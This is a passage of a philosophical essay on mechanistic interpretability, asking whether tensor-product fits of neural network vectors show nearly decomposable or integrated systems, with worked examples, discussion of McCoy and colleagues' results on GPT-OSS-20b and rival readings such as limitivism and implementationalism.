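The derivations do more than restate linearity. Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula only to reproduce vectors, and with little further adjustment it predicted analogies, the success and failure of probes, and the effects of edits. This is good evidence that the pairs' contributions add up, at least to the extent that these methods depend on them, but it is not evidence that the pairs have reusable parts.

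A modified version of the probe experiment could supply such evidence. Researchers could fit the formula to sentences in which "professor" appears only as an object, then use the fitted formula to build a probe that detects "professor" as a subject. If each word-role pair had its own unrelated vector, the fit would provide no basis for building that probe.

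## Does an imperfect fit mean a network is nearly decomposable or integrated?

There was reason to doubt that neural networks have separable parts long before anyone fitted a tensor product to a trained one. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity*, which has a chapter on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, treats connectionist networks as integrated systems. This reading makes sense because each unit only adds up its inputs and passes on a result, many of the same units and connections take part in every response, and what the network can do depends on how they fit together. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, for example, all verbs share the same connections, so no group of units is dedicated to irregular verbs.

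Sums of tensor product bindings reproduce most of the variation in many networks' vectors, which suggests that these networks are nearly decomposable. But the sums rarely reproduce all of it, and the variation they miss could depend on the organization of the whole.

### Systems that resist division

Philosophers who study the brain disagree about what to conclude when a system is hard to divide into parts. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that mechanistic explanation consists of decomposition and localization, and that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. If so, philosophers must either stretch the notion of mechanistic explanation or accept that some good explanations are not mechanistic. Bechtel, in *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001),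 grants that decomposing a complex system is extremely challenging, but holds that decomposition is compatible with the system's complexity and provides the foundation for studying how the whole changes over time.

*Getting over Atomism* takes a middle position, arguing that critics of decomposition are really attacking atomism, roughly the idea that each part has a single function in all circumstances. A brain region might do different things in different contexts, but if researchers can specify what it does in each, they have still decomposed the system.

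Those arguments are about brains, but researchers who study how trained networks work face a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how best to decompose a network as a core open problem, because neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't match meaningful functions. Bechtel and Richardson's reading would lead us to expect this mismatch. However, the mismatch concerns only the parts visible in a network's design, which do not include bindings.

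### Two ways to take a network apart

Whether a vector splits into bindings is a different question from whether the network's physical parts have separate functions. The letters A and B, with vectors [1, 2] and [3, 1], show the difference. Let the role vectors for first and second position now be [1, 1] and [1, −1]. The list AB is then

[1, 1; 2, 2] + [3, −3; 1, −1] = [4, −2; 3, 1].

Both bindings contribute to all four units, yet the unbinding vectors [½, ½] and [½, −½] recover A and B exactly. If the first unit is set to 0, unbinding gives [−1, 2] and [1, 1] instead, so both letters are recovered incorrectly. The vector therefore divides exactly into bindings even though no unit is dedicated to a single letter.

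A tensor product can also fit poorly when a unit has a clear function of its own. Suppose a unit is 1 when the two letters of a list are the same and 0 when they differ. The best sum of separate contributions from the two letters is 0.5 for every list, so a tensor product with position roles has an R² of 0 for this unit.

Someone could therefore agree with Bechtel and Richardson about the units and still hold that the vectors are sums of bindings. McCoy and colleagues warn that studying neurons one by one will reveal little if the network stores information in directions that don't line up with its neurons. Their results suggest that some of the units of analysis that drive behaviour are products of filler and role vectors.

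Weights can be split in a similar way. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) starts from the observation that mechanisms don't map neatly onto neurons, attention heads or layers. It introduces a method that treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and divides this vector into a sum of components. The matrix that reversed two-letter lists, with one component for each letter's move, is a tiny example of such a sum:

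[1, 1; 0, −1] = [0, 0; 1, 0] + [1, 1; −1, −1].

Both components use the bottom-left connection, but their contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, leaving it with a weight of 0. An experimenter who removed it would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither operation depends on it.

For Bechtel, a model is mechanistic if it identifies a system's components and assigns them specific tasks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires a causal explanation, one that shows why something happens by showing how. A fitted tensor product doesn't meet this standard by itself, since it describes only what a vector contains. Constituent surgery also tests what the bindings cause. Neither method identifies the weights that produce the bindings or respond to them, so a tensor product can fit well even when the network's physical parts are highly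 integrated.

### A misfit that is an interaction

Suppose a network encodes each two-letter list as a single number. The table compares its codes with the best fit that adds one contribution for each letter in each position.

| List | Network's code | Fitted code | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| AB | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| BA | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| BB | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The average code is 2. Lists that begin with B average 3.5 and lists that begin with A average 0.5, so B in first position adds 1.5 and A subtracts 1.5. Likewise, B in second position adds 1 and A subtracts 1. The fitted code for BB is therefore 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5.

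The misfit comes from an interaction between the letters. Changing the second letter from A to B raises the network's code by 1 if the first letter is A, but by 3 if the first letter is B. The fit must use the same contribution in both cases, and it uses 2.

The squared misfits add up to 1 and the squared deviations from the average code add up to 14, so R² is 1 − 1/14 ≈ 0.93. The first letter accounts for 64% of the variation, the second for 29% and the interaction for 7%. By that measure, the code looks nearly decomposable.

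Whether the interaction matters depends on the decoder. A decoder that checks whether the code is above 4 gives the same answers with the fitted codes as with the real ones. One that checks whether it is above 4.75 gives the wrong answer for BB when using the fitted code, which is only 4.5. R² is the same in both cases, so we can't determine from R² alone whether the interaction matters.

Simon's definition of near-decomposability leaves open how small the interactions have to be. Here the decoder's thresholds provide a natural limit. The real code for BB is 1 above the first threshold and 0.25 above the second, so the misfit of 0.5 is smaller than the first margin but larger than the second.

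Surgery can fail where replacing the whole vector succeeds. To turn AB into BB, we add 3, the difference between the fit's contributions for B and A in first position. This gives 1 + 3 = 4, but the real code for BB is 5. The edited code is not above 4, so even the first decoder gives the wrong answer. It keeps AB's misfit of −0.5, while BB's misfit is 0.5, so the error is 1, twice the error from replacing the whole vector. The nearly perfect edits to the small letter networks are therefore stronger evidence of separable bindings than their substitution accuracy is.

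### Roles can absorb an interaction

The interaction disappears if the second position has two roles, "second, after A" and "second, after B". The contributions can then be:

| Role | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 |
| Second, after A | 0 | 1 |
| Second, after B | 0 | 3 |

These reproduce all four codes exactly, so R² rises to 1 even though the network hasn't changed. But the formula now needs six contributions to describe four lists, which is no simpler than listing the codes.

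Taken to the extreme, this approach would fit any network. If the role of the last letter in a six-letter list could depend on all five letters before it, there would be 26<sup>5</sup>, or about 11.9 million, versions of the last position. Each list would then have its own contribution, so the formula could assign any vector to any list.

A network can therefore be nearly decomposable under one role scheme and not under another. For example, no role scheme designed by people closely fitted the recurrent network that translated SCAN commands, but a learned scheme did, partly because it let a word's role depend on other words in the command. The learned roles capture some of the interaction between words that looks like integration under the simpler schemes.

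Simon's building has the same feature. Heat flows slowly between its rooms. If we counted the whole building as one room, it would be true but useless to say that no heat flows between rooms.

Roles that depend on context can be legitimate. In arithmetic, a digit after a multiplication sign has a different role from a digit after a plus sign. The contextualist view in *Getting over Atomism* suggests counting a decomposition into such roles as successful. That seems reasonable as long as the contexts are few and researchers can state them in advance. The 47 rules for the learned roles in the SCAN network are a borderline case, because some are so odd.

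Penalizing each role scheme for its number of roles as well as its misfit would make comparisons fairer, because a scheme would have to reduce the misfit enough to justify its extra roles. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies a similar idea to weights by looking for components that give the shortest description of a network's mechanisms. Testing predictions on withheld filler-role pairs is another safeguard, because a role that occurs with only one filler provides no basis for predicting what another filler would contribute.

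### Four explanations of a misfit

A misfit has at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network uses other roles | A scheme with no more roles, chosen in advance, fits new inputs better and makes edits more accurate |
| The misfit is noise | Exchanging the misfits of different inputs does not change the network's behaviour on any task |
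| The misfit has useful content that isn't symbolic | Removing it makes predictions of the next word worse but leaves answers about who did what unchanged |
| The network has no role-filler structure | A filler's contribution varies with context under every compact role scheme, and fits can't predict withheld pairs |

A better role scheme is hard to rule out, as networks that sort letters show. McCoy and colleagues added a scheme in which a letter's role is its place in alphabetical order. It fitted best for perceptrons, with a substitution accuracy of 98%, and for standard transformers, with 87%. Wickelroles, which define a letter's role by its neighbours, fitted best for GRUs, with 94%, and for bottleneck transformers, with 98%. Several schemes fitted better than a bag of words, so the researchers suggest that a complete scheme might combine alphabetical order, position and neighbouring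 letters. They also suggest that the networks might have only a rough tensor product structure. A combined scheme would have so many roles that a better fit alone would not show which explanation is right.

A trained network normally gives the same vector each time it receives the same input, so the misfit is a fixed function of the input. It can be called noise only in the sense that it has no effect on later stages or makes them work worse. The chains of edits to the SCAN network come close to the test in the table, because the output stayed correct even though the vector kept the original command's misfit. In that network, the misfit seems to be noise, at least for the one task the network performs.

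McCoy and colleagues think deviations from symbolic structure in other networks may be useful. English speakers say "strong tea" and "a powerful engine", but rarely "powerful tea". This is a fact about pairs of words, so a sum of separate contributions from each word can't represent it. A network that predicts text needs many such facts as well as the systematic structure of sentences, and combining the two might be one of its strengths.

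Facts of this kind could explain some of the misfit in language models' full-stop vectors. To check, researchers could replace the full-stop vector with the fitted one and compare the model's next-word predictions. The experiments that replaced GPT-OSS-20b's input vectors don't test this, because facts like the one about tea hardly matter for those tasks.

The boundary between symbolic and non-symbolic content may also be less sharp than it appears in the table. Smolensky and others have developed Gradient Symbol Systems, in which a role can have a weighted blend of fillers, or a filler a blend of roles. McCoy and colleagues propose extending their method to such blends. If a network's representation leaves open whether a word is a subject or an object, that might then count as a graded binding instead of a misfit. But if the weights can depend on the rest of the sentence without limit, blends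 can fit any interaction, just as roles can.

The last explanation is hard to establish because nobody can try every role scheme. For example, it remains unresolved for the bidirectional recurrent networks that McCoy and colleagues could not fit in 2018. A more direct test is to replace the first item with the same new item in many lists that have the same length and the same original first item. Every scheme based only on position predicts the same change in the vector, whatever the other items are. If the changes vary widely, none of these schemes fits.

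More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Part of a misfit could come from a poor choice of roles, while another part helps the network predict text.

### When the fitted vectors work better than the real ones

Limitivism is the view that networks approach symbol systems in a limit but realize them only approximately. It implies that when the fit is imperfect, the network's vectors fall short of an ideal symbolic structure that still explains much of what the network does. McCoy and colleagues find the most direct support for this in a surprising result about complex sentences, such as one in which a polite runner avoids a magician.

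The decoder wrote out 71% of new sentences completely correctly when given GPT-OSS-20b's middle-layer vector at the full stop, and 96% when given the fitted vector with bidirectional roles, although it was never trained on fitted vectors. If errors on different words were independent, these rates would correspond to 97.2% and 99.7% of words correct in a twelve-word sentence. The decoders for the other language models also did better with the fitted vectors, often by a large margin.

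McCoy and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model's vectors contain a role-filler structure with errors. In their view, the decoder learns to rely on the structure, but the errors sometimes cause it to produce wrong outputs. The fitted formula has the same structure without the errors, so the decoder does better with it. They argue that the structure must in some sense be present in the real vectors, since the decoder learned to use it from those vectors alone.

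A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 if the second noun is "magician" and −1 if it is "sailor", plus an error that depends on the rest of the sentence. The error is equally likely to be any value between −1.5 and 1.5, and the decoder uses only the sign of the entry. The error reverses that sign in one sixth of sentences, so the decoder is right 83% of the time. Fitting the formula to many sentences averages out the error and recovers 1 and −1. The decoder is always right when it is given these values instead.

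But a different model gives the same result. Suppose the entry is 1 or −1, without error, in two thirds of sentences, and 0 in the rest because the language model failed to record the noun. The decoder has to guess in that remaining third, so it is again right 83% of the time. The average contribution is now ⅔ or −⅔. The formula adds it in every sentence that contains the noun, including those where the real vector does not record it, so the decoder is again always right with the fitted vectors.

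In the second model, the formula builds each vector from the complete list of words and positions, so a fitted vector can contain words that the network has lost, just as a role scheme can draw distinctions that the network doesn't make. The real vectors have perfect symbolic structure in some sentences and incomplete structure in others, rather than the same imprecise structure everywhere.

Two other explanations depend on the decoder. It might have learned accidental features of the real vectors in its training sentences, which would cause errors on new ones. In that case, a larger decoder with more training data might close much of the gap. Or the misfit might help the language model predict the next word but make the real vectors harder for the decoder to turn back into sentences.

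Training better decoders on the real vectors would help separate these explanations. If a better decoder reached 96%, the vectors must contain the information. If accuracy stayed near 71% however good the decoder, it would become more likely that the information was lost. Researchers could also measure how strongly each word's binding is present in each sentence. Gradual variation around a typical strength would favour McCoy and colleagues' interpretation, while bindings that were either at full strength or absent would favour the second model.

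McCoy and colleagues found a similar result for the older sentence encoders in 2018, when they also trained classifiers directly on fitted vectors. For every encoder except Skip-thought, these classifiers did nearly as well as those trained on the original vectors, and sometimes better. This makes it less likely that the result for language models is peculiar to one decoder. But those fitted vectors also came from the exact words of each sentence, so lost information could explain this result too.

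McCoy and colleagues also base their case for limitivism on their edits to GPT-OSS-20b, which succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. They conclude that the model responds to the bindings, but not in precisely the way a symbol system would. The failed edits are weak evidence for that difference, because some of them could be mistakes the model would make anyway. To check this, researchers would need to compare the edits' success rate with the model's accuracy on the same problems when they change the text instead.

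### Does the misfit shrink?

Even if a network's actual vectors are imprecise versions of symbolic ones, this doesn't show that networks approach symbol systems in a limit. McCoy and colleagues take no position on which limit matters. The candidates they mention are training, size, precision, noise, and making soft choices more discrete, as when attention comes closer to selecting a single token.

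The comparison between 71% and 96% involves one network and an idealized description of it. Evidence for a limit would have to come from a series of networks, or from one network at several stages of training. The Pythia models are suitable because their developers built them to compare models across training and scale, and Pythia-12b is among the seven models McCoy and colleagues fitted. Limitivism would gain support if the harmful part of the misfit shrank steadily with size or training. If it levelled off, the deviations would look more like a permanent feature of how the models work.

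Such a study should track behaviour as well as R², because R² could fall even as a model's use of the bindings became more exact. This would happen if a larger model reproduced sentences more reliably while more of the content of its vectors encoded facts about particular combinations of words.

### Three rival readings

Eliminativists can argue that the fits reflect the tasks more than the networks. McCoy and colleagues chose simple, rigid tasks and supplied the roles themselves. Any network that succeeds at such tasks will have vectors that vary with the symbolic description. Language models also learn from text written by people, so regularities in their vectors may come from that text. In ordinary language, where the rules are less tidy, symbolic descriptions might be "occasionally useful but often misleading", a phrase that McCoy and colleagues quote from McClelland and others.

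This is a serious objection to generalizing from the templates, but it is weaker within them. There, the formula correctly predicts the effects of edits and, except in arithmetic, the contributions of many pairs withheld from the fit. There would be no reason to expect either from a description that merely summarized the network's successes.

Implementationalists can accept nearly all the results and deny that the misfit is interesting. The voltages in a computer chip also vary, but engineers don't say that the chip only approximates symbols, because each voltage counts as a 0 or a 1. On this view, the list-reversing networks implement a symbolic program, and their misfits are like the variation in the voltages. An implementationalist would also expect performance to be better with fitted vectors, since a cleaner signal is easier to read.

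Digital circuits, however, restore each signal to a standard level before passing it on, so small errors don't accumulate. A transformer's residual stream carries its contents forward and adds to them, and nothing in that design guarantees that small errors will be corrected. Implementationalism also has trouble with networks that fail on new combinations of familiar elements, since a system with true variables should be able to bind any filler to any role. McCoy and colleagues add that even an exact implementation in a network might differ from a conventional program, because it could degrade gracefully when damaged and learn from data by small adjustments.

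The results that depend on context matter most to a defender of integration. The formula seems to miss interactions between words in language models' full-stop vectors, and the best fit to GPT-OSS-20b needs two-part roles that differ from token to token. On this reading, the bindings look separate only because researchers have put much of the system's organization into the roles.

These results fit Bechtel's weaker notion of an integrated system, in which the parts have specific tasks but interact heavily. They conflict with the strong notion, in which nobody can assign separate functions to the parts, if the parts are bindings. The strong notion would then imply that exchanging one binding should disturb the rest of the sentence. But when McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective from the object to the subject, GPT-OSS-20b gave the intended sentence in 98% of cases, with every other word in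 place. If the parts are units and weights, the edits don't count against the strong notion, because each edit changes every number in a vector and a single unit may contribute to all the bindings.
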